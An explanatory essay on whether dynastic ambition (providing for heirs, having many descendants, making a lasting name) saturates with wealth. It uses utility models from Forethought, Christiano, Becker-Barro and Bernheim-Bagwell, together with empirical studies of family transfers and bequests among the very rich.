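# Dynastic ambition: does the wish to provide for descendants have a limit?

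## Does self-interest run out?

Dynastic ambition is the wish to do something for one's family line, and it takes three forms. Some people want their heirs to live in comfort (provision), some want many descendants (number), and some want a name or a plan to last long after their death (permanence). A founder can hold all three wishes at once.

The standard economic explanation for why most wants weaken as people grow richer is that marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of resources, falls for most goods. A tenth coat, for example, is less useful than the first. A desire is saturated when more resources add almost nothing, and open-ended if more resources always satisfy it further, however many a person already has. The desire for food saturates, but it is much less clear whether the desire for descendants does. The answer affects what very rich people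 will do with their money, and it particularly interests writers on the long-term future because they think about fortunes far larger than any that exist today.

### The argument from abundance

Many people expect great wealth to make its owners generous. Most of us care a lot about ourselves and a little about everybody else, but our own wants are soon satisfied. Concern for others weakens more slowly, because there are so many people to help and curing the thousandth patient does as much good as curing the first. So as a fortune grows, each additional dollar does less for its owner but nearly as much as ever for strangers, and eventually the owner gives the additional dollars to strangers.

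Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill set out this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine a world where advanced AI has automated the economy and made society's decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. On this argument, someone in that world with even a weak preference for promoting the good would spend almost everything on it.

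A small example shows how a weak preference can take over a whole fortune. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

U = ln(c) + k·x

where c is the money they spend on their own consumption, x is the money they spend on some wish that never saturates, and k is a small number that measures how much they care about that wish. The natural logarithm, ln, is a common way to write down a want that weakens. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69, so the step from $1 million to $2 million does no more for the person than the step from $1,000 to $2,000.

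If a person spends c on themselves and x on the wish to provide for descendants, one more dollar of c adds 1/c to utility and one more dollar of x adds k. The person does best to spend only on themselves until c reaches 1/k, and to put every dollar after that into x. With k at one in a million, own consumption stops at $1 million. A second million of own consumption would add 0.69 to utility, while the same million spent on x adds 1.

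| Fortune | Own consumption | Spent on x | Share spent on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $9 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |

With $50,000 to spend, the person in the table gets twenty times as much from a dollar spent on themselves as from a dollar spent on x, so they spend nothing on x. An acquaintance who knew them only at that level of wealth would reasonably call them selfish. With a billion dollars and the same preferences, they would spend 99.9% of the money on x. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the general form in a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*. One part of the utility function flattens out and the other is linear, so whatever money is left over goes to the linear part.

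The logarithm has no ceiling, though. If k is zero, the same person spends the whole billion on themselves and gains a little even from the last dollar. Their own consumption stops at $1 million only because some other use of the money does more at the margin. The stopping point depends on k. If k is one in a billion, it is $1 billion, and a person with exactly that much keeps all of it. So self-interest in this model never strictly runs out, but if the fortune is large enough and there is another use the person values, that use eventually does more for them than further spending on themselves.

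### What x can stand for

Under the formula, money goes to whichever wish saturates most slowly, which could be the wish for more descendants. The formula doesn't require x to be kind.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point with other examples. They accept that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, but they deny that those preferences must be altruistic. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might want more and more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody, or want more galactic art installations than a rival has. MacAskill's short summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives the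 example of people collecting galaxies like stamps.

Two of these wishes, the copies and the shrines, are dynastic or close to it, and such wishes can crowd out generosity. Adding a third term to the example gives U = ln(c) + k·x + m·y, where x is now help for strangers and y is spending on descendants. If k stays at one in a million and m is two in a million, own consumption stops at $500,000 and everything above that goes to descendants. Strangers get nothing, whether the fortune is a billion dollars or a billion billion, even though the person cares about them half as much as about descendants. This happens because both wishes are linear (each dollar adds as much as the last), so every remaining dollar does more good, by the person's own measure, when spent on the stronger one.

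Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a similar case, in which people want basic goods with falling returns, want simulations of themselves or of people living by their own culture with constant returns, and care very slightly about a good that everyone values. A dictator who owns all of a $100 trillion world spends $400 on the basic goods and the rest on the simulations. Forethought picked the numbers behind the $400 for illustration, but the split follows from the shape of the preferences.

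The result is less extreme if the wish for descendants weakens slowly instead of staying constant. If 0.1 times the square root of y replaces m·y, more descendants always help, but each dollar helps less than the one before, and strangers start to receive money once the family has had $2.5 billion. So a wish without a limit can still eventually be outweighed by a linear one, though possibly only at a fortune larger than the person will ever own.

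Even if everyone's strongest wish is linear and private, people might still agree to fund a shared good. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, and ends up a thousand times better off. But each would prefer that the others fund it. Forethought models a voluntary contract among 100 million people, with a benefit worth $900 to each signer at a cost of $1. When people care little enough about the shared good, the deal goes through about one time in 100,000. Forethought therefore leans towards governments that tax. A lone dictator would have nobody on Earth to make such a deal with.

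Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that timing matters too. People who are still short of ordinary goods will settle for them in a bargain. Once they are very rich, only the linear wish remains, and satisfying it takes a lot of resources. On this view, abundance could make a person with dynastic ambitions harder to please.

### Has wealth made people generous so far?

In an online exchange about the future of human selfishness, one participant guessed that selfish desires will be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone is much richer, and that moral values, which can absorb resources at any scale, will then dominate spending. They allowed that this might be a failure of their own imagination. The other replied, without claiming to settle the matter, that people spend the vast majority of their income on themselves, their family and their friends, and that people today are far richer than their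 ancestors without obviously giving a larger share to charity.

Billionaires, like other people, give away only a small part of the income their wealth could earn, which counts against a simple version of the argument from abundance. This fits a rival model that Forethought also considers, in which people spend a fixed share of their money on each kind of good. If a person's utility is 95 ln(c) + 5 ln(x), they spend 5% on x whether they have $100,000 or $100 billion. Such a person can be modelled as two agents, one selfish and one public-spirited, who bargain over the budget. The split never changes if both agents have logarithmic utility, but the public share rises with wealth if the public-spirited agent's utility is linear.

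However, we cannot decide between these models from a flat record of giving. If k is one in a trillion, a person's own consumption is capped at $1 trillion, and nearly every fortune in history lies in the range where the first model also predicts no giving. The record shows that ordinary wealth does not by itself make people generous, but it is much weaker evidence about fortunes a million times larger.

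### Christiano's optimism

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reached a hopeful view by another route in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). His argument is about which values survive into the very long run.

Christiano argues that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has grounds to survive and gather resources now. A person who wants a universe of happy people will compete for the same resources, with the same methods, as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Evolution has looked more selfish than this because animals do not plan far ahead and parents cannot pass on their values intact. Among planners who can do both, Christiano thinks, selection rewards patience. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the future may have more children as a way to influence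 it. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years will spend their political influence on that instead of on this year's victories. He thinks preferences about "what happens to me" will eventually die off.

Christiano's account of what patient people want relies on his impressions, which he admits come mostly from academics and intellectuals. His impression is that people who think about the far future tend to reach judgments that others would praise, and mostly want to reflect before settling anything permanently. Their attachments to nation, family or self seem to him sensitive to fairness, and only "a modest distortion" of concern for everyone. He expects a bargain among humanity's long-term interests to turn out perhaps ten times worse than an outcome based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

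The argument about patience is persuasive for purely personal wants, which do little to shape the far future. But dynastic wishes are about the far future, so the argument doesn't rule them out. In Christiano's own example, a man who wants a universe full of copies of himself has as strong a motive to save and expand as the altruist does. On his account, such people have been held back because children are very lossy copies, and a founder cannot fix what the heirs will want. Christiano expects that obstacle to weaken if people ever gain direct control over the values of the next generation, which he thinks machine intelligence might bring.

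Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes them all. His simplest objection is that fanatics care about the future too. In one run of his model, well-meaning long-term thinkers start as 1% of the population and spread 1.5 times as fast as the short-sighted majority, while fanatics start at 0.2% and spread faster still. The well-meaning group grows to just over a fifth of the population, then shrinks as the fanatics take over. Crawford does not think any group would keep such a lead forever, and he concludes only that nobody should be confident. The arithmetic would be the same if a patient dynasty replaced the fanatics. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that patient values might not have time to win if people settle the big decisions early.

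Christiano's remark about modest distortion concerns how good the result would be, not whether the founder's wants have a limit. Wanting one's own descendants to flourish may well resemble wanting people to flourish, at least from the descendants' side, and it does not resemble wanting shrines. But neither wish suggests that the founder will stop wanting more.

### Is care for one's line self-interest?

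The forum participant counted spending on family as selfish, which is common but questionable. A mother who goes hungry so that her child can eat is not selfish in any ordinary sense, though she would not do the same for every child in the city.

In *Self and others*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1971) called this middle ground self-referential altruism. It is concern for other people, for their own sake, that picks those people out by their relation to oneself, for example as my children or my country. Broad contrasted it with Neutralism, the view that one person's good matters no more than another's and that everyone's duty is to aim at the greatest total good. He thought common-sense morality is mostly self-referential.

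Broad also explained why people feel this way. Societies whose members will make sacrifices for the group, and for smaller groups within it, tend to outlast both societies of egoists and societies whose members would sacrifice themselves just as readily for outsiders. After a long period of conflict, the survivors are societies that praise sacrifice within the group and discourage it beyond. Broad concluded that a Neutralist need not be troubled when common sense disagrees, since people would feel this way even if Neutralism were true. His account also gives some reason to think the feeling would persist as people get richer, because it concerns whose good counts, and getting richer does not obviously change that.

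Provision for heirs fits Broad's phrase best, because there are people it benefits and the founder wants them to benefit. The wish for a lasting name is closer to plain self-interest. The wish for many descendants is harder to classify, since those descendants do not exist until someone acts on the wish. The argument from abundance divides wants into selfish ones that saturate and altruistic ones that do not, but dynastic wishes belong partly to each group. How quickly each wish weakens matters more for predicting where the money goes than whether the wish is called selfish or altruistic.

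### What it would take to have enough

A founder may want a family firm, or a set of instructions, to survive for a century. More money makes survival more likely, but the chance cannot rise above 100%. If each doubling of the endowment halves the risk of failure, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the gains shrink while the cost doubles, and the founder soon has little reason to add more. The wish becomes open-ended when the founder wants the firm or instructions to last as long as possible. If money can always buy another hundred years at about the same price, permanence behaves like the 2,000 years of bliss. Rivalry has a similar effect, because someone who wants the most famous name has enough only until a competitor builds a bigger monument.

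The wish for more descendants would saturate if, beyond some number, the next one hardly mattered. Many parents who could afford more children stop at two or three. The wish may saturate early in most people, or they may stop only because children take time, which money cannot fully replace. Copies of oneself might not need a parent's time. If each descendant or copy costs about the same and the founder values each as much as the last, the wish is linear in resources and can stand in for x unchanged.

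The wish to provide looks the easiest to satisfy. If the person who stops at $1 million has two children and cares about each child's consumption half as much as their own, each child gets $500,000. The family takes $2 million in total, which leaves a billionaire 99.8% of their wealth for x. A footnote in Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a person for whom the future is about as good as it can be so long as "me and my friends and family live good lives". Such a person is easy to satisfy, provided that "family" means the people now alive.

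Declining concern for later generations may not limit how much a founder wants to leave them. Suppose every descendant also has two children, and ignore investment returns and marriages between cousins. If the founder's concern halves with each generation while the number of heirs doubles, the four grandchildren get $250,000 each, which is $1 million again, and every later generation also gets $1 million. A $1 billion fortune then pays for 999 generations and leaves nothing for x. If concern instead falls to a third with each generation, an endless line of descendants gets only $2 million in total.

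## Becker and Barro's model of the endless family

Economists' standard way of modelling concern for a whole line of descendants grew out of an argument about government debt. Suppose a government borrows money, gives it to today's adults and leaves their children to pay the tax that repays the loan. The adults seem to gain, because many of them will be dead when the tax is due. The opposing view, that the borrowing makes nobody richer, is usually named after the economist David Ricardo. *Debt Versus Tax Financing of Government Spending* (1980), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, treats the dispute as a question of whether people count the debt as wealth.

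Robert Barro, an American economist, argued in a 1974 article that they do not, provided parents care about their children in a certain way. Barro's parent cares about the child's welfare, and the size of the gift matters only for what it does to that welfare. The child will be a parent of the same kind, so the child's welfare includes the grandchild's. In symbols,

U0 = v(c0) + a·U1

where U0 is the parent's welfare, c0 is the parent's consumption, v(c0) is the satisfaction it brings, U1 is the child's welfare, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the parent cares about it. But U1 is itself v(c1) + a·U2, and substituting again and again gives

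U0 = v(c0) + a·v(c1) + a²·v(c2) + a³·v(c3) + ...

If a is one half, a grandchild's consumption counts for a quarter as much as the parent's own, and a great-grandchild's for an eighth. Alan Rogers has estimated how fast the weight given to each generation should fall. The parent may never have thought about the great-grandchild, but handles money exactly as a person who expected to live forever would.

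Such a parent undoes the government's loan. Say the parent planned to leave $50,000, receives $1,000 from the government, and knows the child will owe $1,000 plus interest in tax. The parent saves the $1,000 and adds it, with the interest, to the bequest. The child pays the tax out of the larger bequest, and both consume what they would have consumed anyway. This works only if money already passes between them. A parent who planned to leave nothing, and would have taken money from the child if that were possible, spends the $1,000.

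In Barro's model the family never ends, so a founder always has later generations to leave money to. But if each generation has a fixed number of people, and each person's satisfaction levels off as they get richer, the founder's wish to provide for them levels off too.

### Letting the founder choose how many

Gary Becker, who applied economics to marriage and family life, joined Barro in dropping the fixed number. In Becker and Barro (1988), *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, parents choose how many children to have as well as how much to spend on them. They maximise what the two economists called dynastic utility:

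U = Σ a^t · N^(1−e) · c^s

Here t is the generation, with the founder at 0, and Σ adds up the terms for all generations. N is the number of descendants in generation t, and c is what each of them consumes. As before, a is the weight on the next generation. The exponent s, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly satisfaction levels off as consumption rises. With s at one quarter, a person needs sixteen times the consumption to be twice as satisfied.

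The exponent e, also between 0 and 1, sets how fast a parent's concern for each child falls as the number of children rises. Each of n children gets a weight of n^(−e), so together they count for n^(1−e). If e is one half, each of four children matters half as much as an only child would, and the four together matter twice as much. If e were 0, a tenth child would matter as much as the first, and if e were 1, ten children together would matter only as much as one child who lived equally well.

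Two generations are enough to see what a growing fortune does. The founder has wealth W, and raising each child costs q before the child consumes anything. Setting a to 1 for simplicity, the founder maximises

c0^s + n^(1−e) · c1^s, subject to c0 + n(q + c1) = W

The following illustration uses the round numbers e = 1/2, s = 1/4 and q = 1, which are not estimates of anyone's real preferences.

The children's budget can go toward having more children or giving each child more to consume. Having 1% more children costs 1% of the budget and raises the children's part of the sum by half of 1%. Giving every child 1% more to consume raises it by only a quarter of 1%, but costs less than 1% of the budget because the cost of raising the children stays the same. The two options are equally good when consumption makes up half of what each child costs, so c1 = 1. In general, c1 = s·q/(1−e−s). This doesn't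 depend on W, so a richer founder has more children and leaves each of them no better off.

The founder chooses their own consumption so that the last dollar does as much good spent on themselves as on the children. Another dollar adds a quarter of c0^(−3/4) if the founder consumes it and a quarter of n^(−1/2) if the children share it. These are equal when c0 = n^(2/3).

| Children | Founder consumes | Each child consumes | Total wealth | Founder's share | Share of the next dollar that goes to descendants |
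|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 2,100 | 5% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 2,010,000 | 0.5% | 99.7% |

The founder's own consumption rises with wealth, and is ten thousand times higher with a million children than with one. But it takes up a shrinking share of the budget, and almost all extra wealth goes to having more descendants.

This doesn't depend much on the particular numbers, but the model gives sensible answers only if e + s is less than 1. Suppose the founder has 100 units for children. If s is one quarter, the best plan is 50 children who consume 1 each, which scores about 7.1, against 3.2 for a single child who gets everything. If s is three quarters, so that e + s is 1.25, the single child scores 31 and the 50 still score 7.1. If fractions of a child were possible, a tenth of a child would score 56. The founder would always want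 fewer and richer heirs, so no plan would be best.

The same condition, that e + s is below 1, also determines how a founder divides a fortune. When the founder splits the money well, satisfaction from descendants grows with spending on them raised to the power 1−e, and satisfaction from the founder's own consumption grows with that consumption raised to the power s. Because s is below 1−e, satisfaction from descendants levels off more slowly as spending rises. Any founder for whom the equations work will therefore spend a larger share on descendants as the fortune grows. Becker and Barro assumed preferences of this shape, so the result is not evidence that real people have them.

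The wish has no limit in the illustration, but it weakens roughly as a square root, so a steady concern for strangers can eventually outweigh it. If one unit spent on strangers always adds a thousandth of what a first child adds, the founder stops at 62,500 children. If e were close to 0, the wish for descendants would be nearly linear, and the founder would have far more children before turning to strangers. So e matters most for whether a dynastic wish can use up a very large fortune, and nobody has measured it for founders who could have thousands of children.

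### Do the rich have more children?

A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) cites an estimate that raising a child to adulthood in the United States costs $310,605. If q is that amount, the founder in the illustration who has $1 billion would have about 1,500 children and live on roughly $41 million. The 948 wealthiest Americans have 2.99 children on average, according to the same column, and the richest hundred have just over three.

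Assuming that billionaires care less about descendants than the illustration supposes doesn't make the model match real family sizes. Setting a to 1/250 instead of 1 brings a billionaire down to about three children, but a person with $1 million and the same preferences would then want about one ten-thousandth of a child, and plenty of people with $1 million have two or three. With q fixed, the number of children has to rise faster than the founder's own consumption, again because e + s is below 1, whereas real family size barely changes across a thousandfold difference in wealth.

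The usual explanation for why richer parents have fewer children is that they spend more on each one. Money that could have paid for a fourth child goes on schools, houses and a start in life for the other three. The Oman Observer's *People in rich countries have fewer children* suggests that many parents stop at one or two because they love the children they have and want to give them the best lives possible. Raising children also takes time, and parents who earn more give up more income for each hour they spend on it.

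Becker and Barro's equations can account for part of this. In the illustration, if wealth and the cost of raising a child both double, the founder has the same number of children and gives each of them twice as much. If the cost grows faster than wealth, the family shrinks. A country can therefore get richer and have fewer births without any change in parents' preferences. Becker and Barro themselves derived that fertility should fall with faster technical progress and growth in social security, and should rise with the long-term interest rate, altruism, and improving child survival.

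This works better for a country than for a billionaire, who can hire as many nannies as the children need. But a billionaire who wants to know every child personally still runs short of time.

Births can fall because parents have smaller families or because more people have no children, and the two imply different things about the wish for descendants. The Oman Observer cites a working paper that attributes over 60% of the fall in births to smaller families rather than to childlessness. NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* summarises work by the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, who emphasise childlessness. In every country they studied, the share of women without a child at 30 has risen to nearly half or more in the youngest cohorts. Some of those women will have children later, so the two accounts may both be right.

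Within countries, the tendency of poor people to have larger families has been weakening, and in some places it has reversed. The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, reports in *More Babies for the Rich* that higher-income Japanese men had more children than lower-income men in every birth cohort from 1943 to 1975. In recent Swedish cohorts, better-off men and women are more likely to have children than poorer ones. *More Money, More Babies*, from the same institute, attributes the belief that the American poor have more babies to errors in data analysis. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Hopcroft (2022) reports that high-income American men are more likely to be married, while high-income American women are more likely than low-income women to be childless.

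Marriage probably also explains some of the difference in family size. About 74% of American billionaires are married, against 48% of the general population, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *How to Marry a Billionaire*. The comparison with the national birth rate is loose, because that rate estimates births per woman from the current year's births, while most billionaires are men whose families are already complete. Still, a difference of about one child is tiny compared with the difference in wealth.

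A Taipei Times columnist suggests that money lets people have the number of children they want. If so, the typical billionaire wants only about three. Lack of means can't be the whole reason people have small families.

### Everybody's in-laws

Every child in Becker and Barro's model has one parent, whereas real children have two and so connect two families. Bernheim and Bagwell (1988), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, accepted Barro's assumptions, added marriage, and derived absurd conclusions.

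Suppose a young couple gets $10,000 a year from the wife's parents and $6,000 from the husband's. The government takes $1,000 from her parents and gives it to his. Her parents cut their gift to $9,000, and his raise theirs to $7,000. The couple still gets $16,000, and both sets of parents consume what they did before. The transfer between the two unrelated households has no effect because both were already giving to the same couple.

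In their 1986 working paper, Bernheim and Bagwell imagine that every couple has two children and that all the children marry. Each couple is then linked by marriage to 2 other couples through its children, to 10 once its grandchildren have married, and to 42 a generation later. Each of those couples has links of its own. Treating a generation of 25 million couples as a random network, they estimated that links through children alone would join more than 86% of the couples into one group. Links through grandchildren would leave only about 1,119 couples outside it.

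If gifts flow along all those links, the government cannot redistribute anything. When it taxes the rich to help the poor, the money returns to the rich as people along the chain adjust their gifts. A tax on wages doesn't discourage work, because the worker's family network gets the revenue and passes it back. Even prices stop mattering, because a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers in the same network. Because these results are so implausible, Bernheim and Bagwell concluded that the world "is not even approximately dynastic".

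Bernheim and Bagwell argued that Barro's original result about debt already depends on people reasoning about the whole network of family links. If so, the model can't be defended as an approximation in which people understand short links to their own children but ignore long ones through strangers. Suppose the government gives each couple $10 today and taxes each couple in the next generation by $10. A couple with two married children gains $10, while its children's households lose $20 between them. The couple can leave things as they were only if it expects its children's parents-in-law to cover half of the loss, and those parents have to expect the same of their own children's parents-in-law.

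John Laitner's objection has more force, I think, for very rich families.

Laitner (1991), in *Modeling Marital Connections among Family Lines*, let people choose their spouses, and they tended to marry people like themselves. In all the versions he studied, this moved the results away from the conclusion that redistribution has no effect. If rich families mostly marry each other, gifts between in-laws stay among the rich, so a tax that helps the poor works. Billionaires do seem to marry this way. According to an estimate in the Taipei Times column, 95% of them have a partner in an upper-class position.

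Marriage also weakens the founder's reason to give. In a three-generation example, Bernheim and Bagwell show that when the middle generation is generous, money given to one child spreads through the network of in-laws. Each founder sees that a gift would barely change what their own descendants consume, so they keep the money. A founder who wants to enrich one particular line has to stop the other grandparents from giving less in response.

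Bernheim and Bagwell were not sure which assumption to drop. Perhaps many parents give nothing, which would break the chains. Perhaps people enjoy giving for its own sake, or give in exchange for visits and care. They thought intuition counted against the model, since most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than hear that a sibling had won it, and the model implies that they shouldn't mind which.

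### Do families share one purse?

Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested for this sharing directly in *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (1989, published in a journal in 1992), using an American survey that keeps interviewing children after they leave home. If parents and grown children really act as one family, each household's consumption should depend only on the family's total resources, not on who earned the money. They found that who held the money strongly affected who consumed, even among rich parents with poor children, and that relatives' resources had at most a modest effect.

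Their data on consumption covered only food, which people buy even when they are short of money, so the test might have missed sharing of other things. Choi, McGarry and Schoeni (2016), in *Consumption and the extended family*, repeated the test with much fuller spending records from 1999 to 2011. They found that a household with 10% more income than its relatives spent about 2.4% more on food, the same figure as in the earlier work, and about 4% more on the widest measure of consumption. Full sharing would make both differences zero. Relatives' income did affect a household's consumption, but roughly a sixth as much as the household's own income did. When Choi and colleagues looked at changes over four years instead of levels, the ratio was nearer a tenth, and the estimates were shaky.

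Hayashi (1993), in *Is the Japanese Extended Family Altruistically Linked?*, rejected the hypothesis of full sharing even for two generations living together. When the parents received a larger share of the household's income, the household spent more of its food budget on cereal, fish and vegetables, which older people prefer.

These tests include families in which no money changes hands, and Barro's argument does not apply to them. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1995), in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers*, therefore looked only at parents who were already giving money to a child. If such a parent's income rises by a dollar and the child's falls by a dollar, the family's total income is unchanged, so an altruistic parent should give the child exactly one dollar more. The actual increase was less than 13 cents, roughly 5 cents because the parent was richer and 8 cents because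 the child was poorer.

The gap between 13 cents and a dollar is too large to be noise, and the test covers the parents most likely to pass it. These parents were giving their children money, so they seem to care how their children live. But they seem to care more about their own household, and they leave the children to bear most of the children's bad luck themselves.

Altonji and Villanueva, in *The Marginal Propensity to Spend on Adult Children*, estimated that parents pass on 2 to 3 cents of an extra dollar of lifetime resources in bequests and about 2 cents in gifts during life. The founder in the illustration passes on far more: 75 cents even with a single child, or about 37 cents if we leave out the cost of raising the child. But the estimates rise with the parents' income, and these surveys mostly describe ordinary households. The median family in Choi and colleagues' main sample,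 for example, had an income of $51,000.

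## What the very rich do with money they will never spend

Unlike most of the families in those surveys, the very rich don't have to choose between their own needs and their children's. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, calculated that when Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion, he would have had to spend more than $10 million a day just to stop his fortune growing at a 10% return. That figure covers only spending on things that leave nothing behind, such as meals and flights, because someone who buys houses, paintings or sports teams still owns them afterwards. Nearly all of a fortune that size will eventually go to somebody else, so the owner's choices about it should be some evidence of the dynastic wishes of people who have money to spare.

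A large estate doesn't prove that its owner wanted to leave it. The owner may have cared how the heirs would live, as the parent in Barro's model does. Some people enjoy the act of giving, whatever the money does for the recipient, which economists call a warm glow. Others like owning wealth, or the status and power it brings. Some are saving in case they live to 100 or need years of nursing care. A busy person may also earn money faster than they find uses for it, and die before deciding what to do with it.

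| Reason for dying rich | Do childless people save as much? | How do parents divide the estate? | What happens after news of an early death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for heirs | No | More to the poorer child | Money goes to the heirs sooner |
| Pleasure of giving | Perhaps, if they enjoy giving to others | Equally, or by custom | Giving may come sooner |
| Wealth enjoyed for itself | Yes | No clear prediction | The owner holds on |
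| Insurance against a long old age | Yes | No clear prediction | The owner spends more |
| Never getting round to it | Yes | By custom or by law | Little, unless the news forces a decision |

These reasons can overlap in one person. Only care for heirs, and sometimes the pleasure of giving, involves a dynastic wish.

### Savers with nobody to save for

If people save for their children, childless people should run their wealth down faster. Michael Hurd tested this in *Savings and Bequests* (1986), using an American survey that followed about 11,000 households from 1969 to 1979. He looked at retired people and left out the value of their homes. Over ten years, households with living children ran down 28% of their wealth and childless households ran down 24%. Among couples, those with children ran down 17% and those without ran down less than 2%.

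The childless couples started with 58% more wealth, which by itself would make their wealth shrink more slowly. So Hurd sorted households into 16 groups by initial wealth and pension income, and compared parents with non-parents within each group over each of five two-year periods. By chance, parents would keep more of their wealth in about 40 of 80 comparisons. Couples with children did so in 33, and single people with children in 42.

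Hurd concluded that most bequests are accidental, because people don't know when they will die and so usually die with something left. In a later paper, *Mortality Risk and Bequests* (1989), he estimated that the bequests people want to leave are small on average. He made a possible exception for the very rich. The survey recorded no single asset worth more than $999,999, and he suspected that extremely wealthy people avoid interviewers. He also remarked that such people don't have time to spend even the interest on their wealth.

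Hurd's test assumes that childless people have no bequest motive, meaning no wish to save in order to leave wealth at death. Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, dropped that assumption. They studied single, retired Americans aged about 70 and over, and compared how much people spent given their wealth, income and life expectancy. Their statistical method sorted people into those who spent as if they wanted to leave money and those who didn't, without assigning anyone to a group in advance.

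Kopczuk and Lupton estimated that about three quarters of their sample wanted to leave a bequest, and that those people spent about 25% less than they otherwise would have. The share was 79% among people with children and 63% among people without, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They expected the group to leave 78% of its wealth behind, and attributed roughly half of that to the wish to leave a bequest.

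A childless person might want to leave money to a niece or a church. But Kopczuk and Lupton acknowledged that their method can't distinguish that wish from other reasons to hold wealth, such as status. Saving for medical bills could also be mistaken for a bequest motive, although they found that people who expected higher bills were no more likely to spend as if they had one.

In Norway, the state pays for nearly all long-term care, which removes much of the worry about medical bills. In *Saving after Retirement and Preferences for Residual Wealth*, Fella, Holm and Pugh (2024) used Norwegian tax records to estimate the strength of the motive to hold wealth until death, separately for households with and without children. The two estimates were almost the same. The motive accounted for about three quarters of the wealth people held at 85, but since childless people had it too, the researchers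 concluded that something other than concern for heirs must be involved.

They left out the richest 1%, the group that matters most here. Carroll has some evidence about this group from the American Survey of Consumer Finances. Among wealthy old people with children, 23% said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with essentially none of those without children. Some of what the parents counted as spending may have been gifts to their children, and only about a tenth of elderly couples are childless, so the comparison includes few childless households. Carroll also used records of Americans who died in 1982 and owed estate tax, in which the childless had almost exactly the same average wealth as the parents.

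Rich people without children don't die visibly poorer than rich parents, which suggests that care for heirs isn't the main reason for large fortunes. The two groups might still save the same amount for different reasons.

### Wealth as a luxury

Insurance against a long old age is a poor explanation for why the very rich save, though it could explain why childless people do. An annuity, which pays an income for as long as the buyer lives, is the obvious protection against outliving one's money. Carroll found that American households over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in annuities and their homes on average, while the richest 1% held only 10% in that form. Annuities don't cover a sudden medical bill, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Carroll also simulated people who save for their own future spending and for emergencies, and who care as much about next year as about this one. Even these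 simulated people accumulated far less than the richest 1% own.

Carroll proposes instead that some people want wealth itself, and that this desire weakens more slowly than the desire for consumption. He called it the capitalist spirit, after the sociologist Max Weber. In his example, another dollar of consumption adds 1/c² to a person's satisfaction and another dollar left unspent adds 1/(1+b), where c is lifetime consumption and b is unspent wealth. A person with total wealth of 1 spends everything, because leaving even one dollar unspent would add less satisfaction than spending it. People with more than that leave some of their wealth unspent, and the share they leave rises as they get richer.

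Most recent studies of bequests use a formula that Mariacristina De Nardi proposed in 2004. It also treats bequests as a luxury, which poorer people don't save for at all. In De Nardi's simulations, accidental bequests could not produce estates as large as real ones, while a deliberate wish to leave money could. But her formula makes the satisfaction from a bequest flatten as fast as the satisfaction from consumption, which matters a great deal for enormous fortunes. A simple version replaces Carroll's 1/(1+b) with 1/(1+b)².

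| Lifetime wealth | Share left unspent, Carroll's example | Share left unspent, De Nardi's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 71% | 45% |
| 100 | 90% | 49.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

In both models, people leave nothing until their wealth passes a certain level. As wealth grows further, they end up leaving nearly everything in Carroll's model but only half in De Nardi's. The half comes from giving equal weight to one's own spending and to bequests, and a stronger bequest motive would raise it to 90% or 99%. So knowing that billionaires leave nearly everything unspent doesn't settle which formula is right. We would need to see how the share changes across fortunes far above the level where saving for bequests begins.

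Kopczuk and Lupton avoided this problem by assuming that each dollar left behind is worth as much as the last. Under that assumption, they estimated that a person with a bequest motive spends up to about $24,000 a year in 1996 dollars and leaves the rest to the estate. Their estimates suggest that bequests are a luxury, because the motive reduced spending considerably in the richest third of their sample and had essentially no effect in the poorest. However, they don't show that the wish to leave more never weakens, because the model assumes it.

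Economists disagree about how fast the bequest motive weakens. Lockwood (2018) proposed that it explains why so many retirees don't buy insurance against the cost of care. People who want to leave money lose less by relying on savings instead, because whatever they don't spend on nursing goes to their heirs. Lockwood's estimates imply a strong motive. Others find that the satisfaction from a bequest fades sooner, and that fear of medical costs explains more of retirees' saving.

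When researchers asked rich people why they save, few mentioned their heirs. In the 1992 Survey of Consumer Finances, 2% of the richest 1% of households called providing an inheritance their most important reason for saving, and 4% put it among their top five. Eight wealthy people in a three-hour focus group about their saving never brought up inheritance. But a person whose shares have risen for thirty years may not think of the gains as saving, and might answer differently if asked who should have the money.

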